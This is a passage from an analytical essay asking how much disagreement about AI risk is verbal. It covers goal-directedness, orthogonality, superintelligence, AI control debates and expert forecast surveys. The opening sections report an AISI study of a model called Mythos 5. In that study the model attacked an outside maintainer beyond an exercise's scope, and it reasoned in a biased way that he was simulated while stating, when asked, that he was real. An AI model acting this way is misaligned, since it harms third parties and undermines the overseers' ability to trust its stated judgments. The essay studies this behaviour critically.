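AISI researchers created such cases in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). When a run becomes too long for a model to process at once, software replaces the record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and applied up to 16 edits suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the outside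 world. Separately, they asked it directly about the maintainer and about what the exercise allowed.

With about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But with all 16 edits, it attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often attacked in circumstances where they answered that an attack would harm real people. For some, this depended on how the researchers worded the question.

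The results count heavily against the view that Mythos 5 was simply mistaken. People could still disagree about whether it "believed" the maintainer was simulated, as it often wrote while attacking, or real, as it answered when asked. They would do better to drop the word "believed" and say what everyone can agree on, which is that the model gave one answer to a question and acted as if another were true.

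Observers can still dispute how far the behaviour extends. Perhaps Mythos 5 was continuing in the style of a hacking contest, where competitors treat everything they can reach as part of the game. If so, it should behave better on other kinds of work, such as bookkeeping. Or perhaps any long and difficult task has this effect. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's training may carry over less well to such tasks than to direct questions. The replays can't be used to distinguish between these explanations, since every one of them resumed in the middle of a hacking exercise. The larger study that followed has the same limitation, because its 100 simulated scenarios were also cybersecurity challenges. A better test would give the model an equally hard task of another kind, with an equally tempting and harmful short cut.

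None of these questions contains the word "goal", and AISI can also explain what went wrong without using the word. In a post about the investigation, AISI (2026) describes alignment as whether a model reliably acts as people intend and keeps within the limits they set. By that standard, Mythos 5 failed whether or not it really had a goal.

### The lesson of the signing apes

One reason to choose these words carefully is that people have been careless with similar words before. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes to use language. In the most famous story from that time, a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird". Admirers thought she had invented a name for it. Sceptics pointed out that she might have been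 naming the water and the bird separately. Summerfield and colleagues think that the ape researchers were too ready to see human traits, relied too much on anecdotes and had no clear theory of what they were testing, and that much of the work on scheming has the same faults.

The original incident was an anecdote in this sense, although a well-documented one. The replays are much better evidence, because the researchers varied the model's context and counted the results. But Järviniemi and colleagues also propose that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", a term from human psychology. Their evidence is that it often gave bad reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For instance, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid reasons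 they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

Errors that all point one way need an explanation, and there are at least two. Mythos 5 may have reached whichever conclusion allowed it to continue, or it may have met so many simulations in training that it expects them everywhere. One could test this with a task that the model may continue only if the people involved are real. If it then gave bad reasons for thinking they were real, "motivated" would be a fair description of its reasoning. If it still insisted they were simulated, it would just have a bias toward expecting simulations.

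### Katja Grace's charge of equivocation

So far, "has a goal" has covered anything from a mouse that likes cheese to a program that would do anything to win. Grace argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that people who make the case for catastrophe give good reasons to expect AI systems with goals in a weak sense, but then draw conclusions that follow only if the systems have goals in a strong sense.

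In the strong sense, a system with goals is a utility maximiser, which assigns a value to every outcome and always takes the action with the highest expected value. Such a system has reason to take control of anything that could help it, which may be nearly everything. It will then conflict even with agents whose goals seem compatible with its own. In Grace's example, one agent wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but if there isn't enough energy for both projects, the agents will fight over it.

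A system can also be good at bringing something about without being like this. Grace imagines a machine made of a huge number of reflexes, of the form "if you are in the hallway, move north", which together keep a house tidy. It is goal-directed in the sense that it reliably produces a tidy house. But it doesn't look for strange new ways to make the house tidier, and it has no tendency to turn into something that would. We can separate the two senses:

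- **Goal-1:** the system reliably brings about a certain outcome in the conditions that people use it in.
- **Goal-2:** the system takes any action that it expects to make the outcome more likely, including new ones, and including gaining resources and preventing interference.

Companies have an obvious reason to build systems with goals in the first sense, since customers want to hand over a task and get a result. Premise 4, that AI systems will have reason to seek power and that some will try, depends on systems having goals in something close to the second sense. Grace adds that if such systems are as destructive as the argument implies, companies have a reason not to build them. Similarly, employers often prefer people who follow the rules to people who will do anything for the firm.

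### Do coherent systems have goals?

Some people have thought that mathematics closes this gap. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy a few consistency conditions, the agent chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Agents that violate the conditions can be exploited. For example, someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the original fruit, three pennies poorer. They argue that a superintelligent system would not let anyone exploit it like that, so it would be a utility maximiser and would have a goal in the strong sense.

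Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher now at Google DeepMind, replied in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) that every possible behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that just twitches is perfectly maximising a function that assigns 1 to the complete history of the world in which it twitches in exactly that way, and 0 to every other history. Yet nobody would say that the robot has a goal or worry that it will seize power. We therefore can't infer anything about what a superintelligent system will do from the fact that it will maximise some utility function.

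MacDermott and colleagues avoid the same triviality by not scoring systems on their own actions. One could similarly reply to Shah by considering only fairly simple utility functions, or only those about the world outside the system, which would rule out the twitching robot. A system that does maximise one of those is likely to be goal-directed, and Shah agrees that a system with an explicit utility function in its program usually would be. But the theorem doesn't show that a superintelligent system's utility function will be simple or about the outside world. The restriction makes the conclusion interesting, but the theorem no longer proves it, so we need some other reason to expect such a utility function.

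Grace offered a different reply in 2021, in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. A system that already cares about things in the world, but inconsistently, loses some of what it cares about, and so has a reason to make itself more consistent. This is a pressure towards becoming a utility maximiser, though not proof that the system will become one. The reply seems right, but it applies only to systems that already have preferences about the world and can revise them, which excludes the tidying machine because it is all reflexes. Shah never denied that there could be other reasons to expect goal-directed AI, and the most important is that people may build it on purpose.

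### How much of a goal does a catastrophe take?

If coherence can't get the argument from goal-1 to goal-2, the argument has to rely on commercial pressure, which Grace may underestimate. A large set of reflexes can tidy a house because houses don't change much, but it couldn't do original research or run a business against clever competitors, since that means finding approaches that nobody has written down. The most valuable systems will be those that are good at finding new ways to get a result, and they will find some that their users would have forbidden. Mythos 5 was working on the kind of task where this ability is useful.

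The disincentive Grace describes also works only for harm that buyers notice and suffer themselves. If an assistant deletes a customer's files, its maker will hear about it. But a system that behaves well as long as people can correct it gives its maker no reason to change anything. Grace accepts that some of the harm would fall on other people, and that companies would therefore choose more goal-directed systems than is best for society.

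A defender can also say that the argument doesn't require true utility maximisers. No physical system is one, because the calculations are too hard. People are quite far from being maximisers, since they are forgetful, inconsistent and often content with what they have, but they still took control of the planet from every other species. Grace concedes that humans are close enough to be alarming. Premise 4 requires a system somewhere between the tidying machine and the ideal maximiser, and the dispute is about how close to the maximiser future systems will be.

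The incident gives some support to each side. Mythos 5 went well beyond the tidying machine: it found a route that its testers hadn't anticipated, and kept to it when the maintainer objected. But it was far from being a maximiser. In 22 of the 25 replays in which it was explicitly told not to attack, it didn't, although attacking might still have got it the data. AISI reports that no model in the exercise tried to break out of its test environment, and nothing that Mythos 5 did would have given it lasting power over anyone. People can agree on all these facts, and on whether to call what Mythos 5 had a goal, and still disagree about whether training will fix such behaviour before models become much more capable, or whether more capable models will get better at hiding it.

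## Is the quarrel over superintelligence a quarrel over the word?

The argument for catastrophe concerns machines that are far better than people at getting results, and many writers call such machines superintelligent. In the book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as any mind that far exceeds "the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The mathematician I. J. Good used a slightly stricter definition in 1965, when he described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, refers only to intelligence "of far greater than human levels" and does not mention domains.

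None of these definitions explains what intelligence is. In 2012, Bostrom used the word to mean roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, or skill at working out how to reach one's ends, whatever they are. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, drawing on more than 70 definitions, had similarly defined it in 2007 as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

A machine could be superintelligent in one of these senses and not in the other. It might plan, negotiate, write software and make money far better than anyone, but be unable to follow an argument in ethics or tell a good poem from a bad one. Such a machine would be extremely good at reaching its ends, but it would arguably fall short of Bostrom's 2014 definition, because ethics and poetry are domains of interest.

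### One argument, two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for catastrophe uses both senses and fails because of it. They reduce the case to two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The second is the orthogonality thesis. If we spell the argument out in five steps, we can see where "intelligence" would have to change its meaning:

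1. People may well build AI that greatly exceeds them in virtually every cognitive domain. (General sense)
2. People could not control such a system. (General sense)
3. A system with any level of skill at reaching its ends can have any final goal. (Instrumental sense)
4. So the system in step 1 could have a final goal that is incompatible with human survival.
5. So it would pose an existential risk to humanity.

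Müller and Cannon accept steps 1 to 3, each in its own sense of "intelligence". They object to step 4 because it takes what is true of skill at reaching ends and applies it to a system that is intelligent in the general sense.

Even if general intelligence includes the instrumental kind, what is true of instrumental intelligence need not be true of general intelligence. Strong legs can go with any degree of fear of water, and champion swimmers have strong legs, but a champion swimmer couldn't be terrified of water, because swimming well also requires something that rules out terror. Müller and Cannon suggest that general intelligence also includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. A person brought up to count grains of sand could wonder whether this was worth doing, and stop. A machine that greatly exceeds us in virtually every domain should be able to do the same.

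Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using the instrumental sense of "intelligence" throughout. AlphaZero plays chess far better than any human but threatens nobody, because it evaluates only positions on the board. To become dangerous, a game-playing machine would have to recognize that someone could switch it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who may decide that the battle isn't worth winning. They ask why a machine that can recognize that it can't win at Go while switched off wouldn't also recognize that some things matter more than winning at Go.

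### Able to change its goals, but with no reason to

A superintelligence could have a moral thought and be unmoved by it. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, points out that the orthogonality thesis concerns only final goals, not moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and still want nothing but paperclips, to use Bostrom's example.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, explains why the paperclip-maker would not normally change its goal after reflecting on it. Suppose something prompts the machine to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It can judge "better" only by the number of paperclips, and switching to ecosystems would mean fewer of them, so it keeps its original goal.

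Häggström allows for exceptions. A more powerful machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip in sight unless the first machine adopted its concern for ecosystems, and promise 10^17 paperclips if it did. The first machine would then best achieve its paperclip goal by giving it up. Because of such cases, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), which Häggström wrote with two colleagues, distinguishes two versions of the thesis. The strong version says that more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal in every environment. The weak version requires only that they be compatible in at least one environment. The exceptions refute only the strong version. The argument for catastrophe requires a claim of intermediate strength, that bad goals could survive in the actual world. Blackmail by a stronger machine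 is hardly the normal case there, so the exceptions do little to weaken the argument.

Müller and Cannon's main evidence is that people reflect on their goals and revise them. But in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, an online discussion that the two philosophers started, one commenter observed that humans are generally intelligent and have had goals as different as proving Fermat's last theorem, entering nirvana and exterminating whole peoples. Some held these goals for decades. This is good evidence that human-level reflection doesn't make everyone converge on decent goals, though a much more capable thinker might be different.

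A machine's goals may also be less open to revision than ours. Dung notes that in reinforcement learning, engineers choose the reward and can make a system very skilled at pursuing a silly one. In one well-known case, a program meant to win a boat race learned to go in circles and collect points instead. Dung leaves open whether a silly reward could teach the full range of abilities that a superintelligence would need, since perhaps only some rewards can.

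*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and argues that intelligence and values can't be wholly separate, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. But even if every intelligent system must have some values, they need not be ours, just as a tiger's values don't stop it from killing goats.

### If there are moral truths

Häggström thinks the argument could fail if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any agent that knows them must act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and is sceptical of it. If it holds, a superintelligent paperclip-maker would eventually stop making paperclips. Even then people might not be safe, because morality might require something that is bad for us. For example, if only pleasure matters, the machine might have to replace us with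 something that produces more pleasure per kilogram.

The third part of the Tall Order resembles a view that philosophers call moral internalism, on which anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey, about 41 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted the view or leaned towards it. Dung argues that the view concerns what counts as a moral judgement, not how clever machines would behave. Internalists accept that a professor of ethics can be a cheat, but they say that such a person doesn't *sincerely* judge that cheating is wrong. Similarly, if a machine announced that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, an internalist would conclude that its announcement was not a real moral judgement.

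An internalist and an opponent could therefore agree about everything the machine will do and disagree only about whether to call its statements "moral judgements". Internalism in this form gives us no reason to feel safer. Someone could still believe that understanding morality well enough *causes* a machine to behave well, but that claim needs evidence about machines.

### Can the instrumental sense carry the whole argument?

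A machine's ability to reach its ends can support steps 1 and 2 if it extends to enough kinds of situation. AlphaZero's doesn't, which is why it is harmless. But a dangerous machine doesn't have to excel at everything that interests us. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), which is sceptical of Bostrom's conclusions, points out that the only domains that matter for a runaway increase in intelligence are those involved in increasing intelligence. Dung adds that an AI might overpower humanity by being better than us in a few strategically important domains, without being a superintelligence. A machine that can't appreciate poetry could still do this.

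We can therefore drop "superintelligent" from the argument and speak of AI that is better than people at whatever decides a struggle for control. Step 4 then no longer requires a change of meaning. Müller and Cannon ask where such a machine's reflections would stop. It could reflect on its goals without limit, but it would still judge them by the goals it has.

That removes the equivocation but doesn't show that the premises are true. One of the philosophers conceded in the online discussion that their version of the first premise, that superintelligence would *definitely* be out of control, may be stronger than the argument requires. Most people who worry about AI say only that superintelligence could be out of control. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad disputes a different claim, that self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average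 human. He argues that this claim rests on poorly supported assumptions about growth, an objection that choosing a definition of "intelligence" won't answer.

Müller and Cannon's conclusion is milder than their charge suggests. They accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very serious, perhaps even catastrophic, damage if people design or use it badly, but they say this would not be due to superintelligence. Häggström counts all intelligence as instrumental, so he could call the same machine superintelligent. To that extent they disagree about a label. The remaining dispute is over whether people could keep control of the machine and whether thinking hard would improve its goals.

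### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the word more radically. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that intelligence isn't well defined when we compare species, can't be measured on a single scale, and isn't what matters for AI's effects. They think power matters instead, and define it as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because of better knowledge and tools.

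Narayanan and Kapoor then do something very like the method of elimination. They say the worry becomes much clearer once we stop using "intelligence" and "superintelligence": AI systems may become more and more capable, this may give them more and more power, and people may then lose control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they want to prevent capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. Their opponents doubt that this is possible and rely on making sure that powerful systems have good goals. So the two sides still disagree when the word "superintelligence" is removed.

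The AI 2027 group replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that they weren't sure how much depended on the word, but thought that avoiding it obscured things. They cited a half-joking 2017 paper that uses the standard objections to superintelligence to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. It is hard to say whether a snake 40 feet long and 6 inches wide is larger than a person, or whether a hot-air balloon has negative size, but a jumbo jet is obviously larger than a person. Similarly, nobody can say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was cleverer than a tree shrew, and anyone who ignored that difference would make bad predictions about both.

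This is a good reply to the complaint that intelligence is ill defined, because a comparison can be clear at the extremes even when it is vague in the middle. But it doesn't answer the complaint that intelligence is the wrong thing to measure. A jumbo jet is larger than its pilot and still does what the pilot wants, so their difference in size, however clear, doesn't determine which one controls the other.

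Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI with something different. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than *people acting with the help of AI*. The AI 2027 group mostly compares it with people on their own. Two subscripts make the difference plain:

- **Superintelligence-1** is AI that is far better than unaided people at nearly all cognitive tasks.
- **Superintelligence-2** is AI that is far better at these tasks than people who use every AI system they can trust.

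If people could always use the machine, they could never do worse than it, because they could hand over the task. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that this is roughly what happens in chess, where a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the computer. But a team like that does well without the human deciding anything, so its success doesn't show that people are in control. If the machine has goals of its own, people can't count on its help and will have only the systems they trust, which may be weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor describe superintelligence as "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined" in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Superintelligence-2 is coherent, though, and whether anyone will ever build it is a substantive question on which the two groups disagree.

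### How good could anyone be at forecasting?

Narayanan and Kapoor think human limitations matter less in most real-world tasks than in chess, where speed is decisive. In many of these tasks, they say, chance limits how well anyone can do, and people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

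The AI 2027 group agrees that some error is unavoidable but sees no reason why the limit on forecasting accuracy should be at the human level. They compare that assumption to learning that the fastest human runs at 25 mph and guessing that this is the speed of light. They argue that human forecasting keeps improving. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began the research that identified "superforecasters", who did better than the previous best, and later methods of combining many people's forecasts did better still. They add that evolution on the African savannah didn't select for accurate election forecasts, so it would be a strange coincidence if it had produced the best possible forecasters.

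Narayanan and Kapoor answered that by "human" ability they meant what people can do with their tools, including AI, and that they had never meant biological limits. They expect this ability to improve. After reading the reply several times, they could not work out where they disagreed with the AI 2027 group.

Much of the exchange was verbal, because one side used "human performance" to mean the performance of a brain and the other used it to mean that of a well-equipped team. The rest of the disagreement is easier to settle by testing than by arguing. The best AI working alone and a trained team with simple tools could answer the same questions about next year's elections, and their accuracy could be compared. The tools would have to be simple because a team that could copy the AI's answers could always match it. The two sides might not expect very different results. The AI 2027 group calls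 forecasting a well-chosen example and admits that there may be little room for improvement. Persuasion matters more than forecasting to the argument for catastrophe, because a system that could talk people into handing over power would not need to take it by force.

### How fast AI spreads

The two groups also disagree about how quickly AI will change the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use them well, and they expect the later stages to take decades. Electricity brought factories little benefit for nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station, until owners reorganised their factories around production lines. Safety concerns slow adoption further. For example, the medical software company Epic made a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds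 of cases in hospitals.

The AI 2027 group thinks this evidence comes from the most cautious users, and that the least cautious will set the pace of adoption. Doctors started consulting ChatGPT while hospitals were still deliberating over sepsis software. The group cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used it for clinical decisions, and another in which legal professionals' use of AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. Their scenario also doesn't depend on the whole economy, because it is enough if AI companies, governments and armed forces adopt AI quickly.

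Some of this is a dispute about the word "adoption". In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. One person could cite the first figure to show that adoption was fast, and another the second to show that it was slow, without disagreeing about either figure. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about doctors. They cite a survey in which most doctors used AI, but that included using it to transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent used it for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent a year earlier. That is hard to reconcile with the 76 per cent figure, even allowing for different questions, so the two sides may also disagree about what doctors are doing.

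Once both sides specify what they are counting, they can ask which count matters. For wages and productivity, it is surely the share of work that AI does. For catastrophic risk, a few powerful users could matter more than millions of occasional ones. The two groups have partly failed to engage with each other on this point, because Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis.

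Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with the AI 2027 group about how fast AI can learn from the world, and this disagreement has little to do with wording. Narayanan and Kapoor say self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because each round of testing had to be made safe before it could be expanded. The AI 2027 group replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. They think the cars took so long because AI needed far more data than a person does, and that this could change.

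### Would control be enough?

Narayanan and Kapoor would control AI systems without first aligning them, using methods from other kinds of engineering, such as giving each system access only to what it needs, monitoring what it does, and shutting it down automatically when it crosses a limit. They don't expect companies to trust a system with important decisions until it has handled smaller ones well. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, and its owners would then switch it off and redesign it. They regard the problem of systems that behave well in tests and badly later as an engineering problem that AI can help to solve.

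The AI 2027 group accepts that ordinary security methods are valuable while AI is close to human level. If AI stayed as limited as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, these methods might work indefinitely. But they are designed for opponents of ordinary ability. A good password won't protect anyone against a hostile intelligence service, so spy agencies carefully check their own staff's loyalty. The group thinks we should likewise make sure that very capable AI doesn't want to harm us.

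Both sides, then, think control is fairly manageable if AI never becomes much more capable than people who have AI to help them. Narayanan and Kapoor say so, and add that control would be easier still if superhuman persuasion proved to be an unfounded worry. So much of the dispute about control is about superintelligence-2. But the two sides also disagree about systems whose capabilities grow without limit, because Narayanan and Kapoor hope to keep power away from them and the AI 2027 group does not believe anyone could.

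### What they wrote together

In July 2025, members of both groups attended a two-day workshop and tried to find something they strongly disagreed on about the near future. To their surprise, they couldn't. Nicholas Carlini, who also attended, drafted an article about what they had in common, and the others revised it until it represented their views. Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

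The article avoids "superintelligence" as far as it can and uses "strong AGI" instead. The authors say that people's different meanings for this term have caused "substantial confusion", so they define it. Strong AGI is something like "humans in the cloud": systems that can learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. They then list eleven points of agreement, of which the first five are mostly predictions:

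1. Before strong AGI, AI will be a normal technology. It will mostly function as a tool and spread gradually, and people whose tasks it takes over will probably find others.
2. If people develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, it will not be a normal technology.
3. AI will probably match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years.
4. Even so, it may still fail at everyday tasks such as booking a flight in 2029, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade.
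5. AI will be at least as important as the internet.

The other six are about what to do. Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. Current systems should not have autonomous control of anything critical, such as nuclear weapons or government decisions. Companies should be open about safety and let independent auditors in, and governments need enough expertise to follow what is happening. The spread of useful AI through the economy is generally good. A rapid, secret increase in AI capabilities would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one.

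The two sides also record where they still differ. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027, gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2035 and 2033, compared with 2028, 2031 and 2031 when they published the scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect it any time soon, and think people will still do many jobs better than the best AI for at least the next 50 years. They also regard strong AGI as a property of a system together with its surroundings, so they think no company could create it just by making a model larger in a laboratory. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect AI companies to automate their own research, after which progress would speed up dramatically.

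The table sorts these disputes by what happens to them once the terms are clear. The article attributes only the confusion over "strong AGI" to wording, so the sorting is an interpretation that neither group has endorsed.

| Apparent dispute | Result | What the groups still disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI a normal technology today? | Dissolved | Nothing, if "normal" means what point 1 describes |
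| Is AI close to matching experts? | Relocated | How much a high test score shows about real work, especially AI research |
| Is superintelligence possible? | Relocated | Whether strong AGI is likely within about a decade, and whether a company could build it without slow feedback from the outside world |
| Is control enough without alignment? | Relocated | Whether controls would hold against systems that are better than the best people |
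| Would automating AI research lead to very rapid progress? | Unaffected | The same question |
| Will people still do many jobs better than AI in 50 years? | Unaffected | The same question |

The one dispute that dissolves may leave an agreement that is partly verbal. The word "normal" has caused trouble from the start, and it worried even a sympathetic writer in Prospect. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that they don't sort technologies into normal and abnormal. They mean that we should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, and they would ideally have called their essay "AI as Technology". AI 2027 can accept the forecast in point 1 without accepting that advice, since it calls for governments to start preparing for something quite unlike electricity.

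Agreement on point 2 is also weaker than it looks. Strong AGI is, by definition, as good as the best people at learning new tasks, so people who lost one job to it could not simply move to another. That makes it easy to agree that strong AGI would not be normal. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept the point while thinking that the situation it describes will almost certainly not arise. They say that their view would have failed or stopped being useful if strong AGI arrived within a decade, but they allow that their framework might survive if it arrived more slowly.

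GPT-6 Astra's high score on ARC-AGI-3 does little to favour the AI 2027 view over Narayanan and Kapoor's, because both groups had said that AI might beat people on that benchmark by 2027 or 2028. Both also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That looks too cautious, since an internal OpenAI model produced the Navier–Stokes proof in 2026. However, mathematics doesn't require the experiments on people or institutions that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to slow AI down.

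Evidence about reliability and AI research could separate the two groups. The AI 2027 team expects AI to stop making bizarre mistakes on simple tasks within ten years, and plausibly within five, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take much longer. Narayanan and Kapoor also say they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself recursively. "Recursive self-improvement" would need a definition too, because AI already helps to develop AI and both groups expect it to do more. They disagree about whether capabilities would then rise very fast or whether the pace of the world outside the laboratory would still limit progress.

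## How much disagreement about AI risk remains when the terms are fixed?

The examples of verbal disputes so far mostly involve a few well-known people, who may not be typical. To find out how much of the wider disagreement about AI risk is verbal, someone would have to take a representative sample of disputes, have the participants restate their views without the contested words, and see what disagreement remained. Nobody appears to have done this. The existing evidence is indirect, but it suggests that wording explains little of the gap between the most and the least worried experts.

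### A count of clashing definitions

*Why They Disagree* comes closest to a count. It analyses what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and early 2026. The researchers used language models to break the guests' arguments into five kinds of premise: current facts, forecasts, causal claims, value judgements and definitions. The models then compared optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones by other speakers, checking whether the conclusions conflicted and which premises clashed. A clash counts as a "root" if settling some other clash wouldn't remove it.

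| Debate | Opposing pairs whose conclusions conflict | Root clashes that concern definitions | Definitions as a share of all premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 82% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| Jobs | 37% | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| Human relationships | 26% | 10.4% | 4.1% |

The debate about relationships, where people argue over what counts as genuine human connection, is the only one in which definitions clash more often than one would expect from how often speakers use them, and the sample is small enough that the difference could be chance. On existential risk, people mainly dispute what will happen and what will cause it.

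The 4 per cent figure covers only definitional clashes, in which two speakers make incompatible claims about what something is. It doesn't estimate how many disputes are verbal, because people in a verbal dispute usually don't make such claims. James's campers, for example, talked about the squirrel, not about the meaning of "round". When two guests use one word in two senses, the models are likely to treat them as contradicting each other about a single claim and to record a clash over causes or forecasts.

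This may have happened in the paper's main example. LeCun concludes that the risks of AI are manageable through gradual development and countermeasures. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. One person could believe both, as most people do about air travel, but the models classified the conclusions as incompatible. They identified seven clashes and labelled none of them definitional. One was over whether step-by-step improvement can guarantee lasting safety, although none of LeCun's premises mentions a guarantee. The two men also disagree about substance, for instance about whether good AI systems could contain a rogue one before it did irreversible harm. Their dispute looks partly verbal, but it is not counted in the 4 per cent.

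The category is also too broad in that it covers definitions of any word. For example, it includes the investor Marc Andreessen's premise that untestable claims are religious speculation, which defines science rather than AI. The measurement is rough, too. When two models found the same clash about existential risk, they agreed on its type about 85 per cent of the time, so a category as small as 4 per cent could easily be off by a large factor. Two people checked how well the models had extracted the arguments, but not how the models had classified the clashes.

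### 2047 or 2116

Another approach is to change a question's wording and see whether the answers change. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. They asked some when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others about "full automation of labour", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. They told both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption by firms, and to ignore cases such as jury service where being human is an advantage in itself.

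An occupation seems to consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence. But the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, and of full automation only by 2116. (To combine the forecasts, the researchers fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.)

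Different people answered the two questions, 1,714 about tasks and 774 about occupations, so nobody had to contradict themselves to produce this result. The researchers assigned the questions at random, which makes it very unlikely that one group had more faith in AI, so the cause must be something about the questions.

Earlier surveys in the same series found a similar gap. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that respondents in 2016 forecast machine intelligence by 2061 but put full automation 122 years away. In 2022, the forecasts were 2060 for machine intelligence and 2164 for full automation. A separate 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), asked about machines that can do "every or almost every task" and also got a forecast of 2060. Adding "almost" seems to matter much less than asking about occupations instead of tasks.

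Grace and colleagues don't know what accounts for the gap, but they list some possibilities, two of which concern meaning. Respondents may have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work, or they may have taken full automation to require that firms actually use the machines, despite the instructions. Other possibilities don't concern meaning. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Also, before forecasting full automation, respondents had to forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to go. Thinking about a hard case first could have made them more cautious without changing what they meant by any word.

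The survey also varied the question format while keeping the definition of high-level machine intelligence the same. Some people gave the year by which it would have a 50 per cent chance of being feasible, and their answers put that point 17 years away. Others gave its probability by certain fixed years, and their answers put the same point 34 years away. Switching from tasks to occupations had a larger effect, from 24 years to 93, but the format of a question can evidently double a forecast without any change in what people mean. The survey report cites a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included examples of other unlikely events.

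Aguilera Briones mentions the dates 2047 and 2116 while arguing that "AGI" has no stable meaning. The dates are poor evidence for that, because the questions behind them both came with definitions and neither used the term. They show instead that long-range forecasts are fragile. They could still start a verbal dispute if one person quoted 2047 as the year experts expect "AGI" and another quoted 2116.

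Wording had much less effect on forecasts of extinction. Each respondent who got a question on this subject saw one of three versions:

| How likely is it that ... | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 5% | 16.2% | 23 points |
| human inability to control advanced AI causes this? | 10% | 19.4% | 26 points |
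| AI advances cause this within 100 years? | 5% | 14.4% | 22 points |

The answers are not quite consistent, because a catastrophe from loss of control can't be more likely than an AI catastrophe of any kind. But the differences between the versions are far smaller than the differences between people who saw the same version. These figures imply that the choice of version accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variance in the answers.

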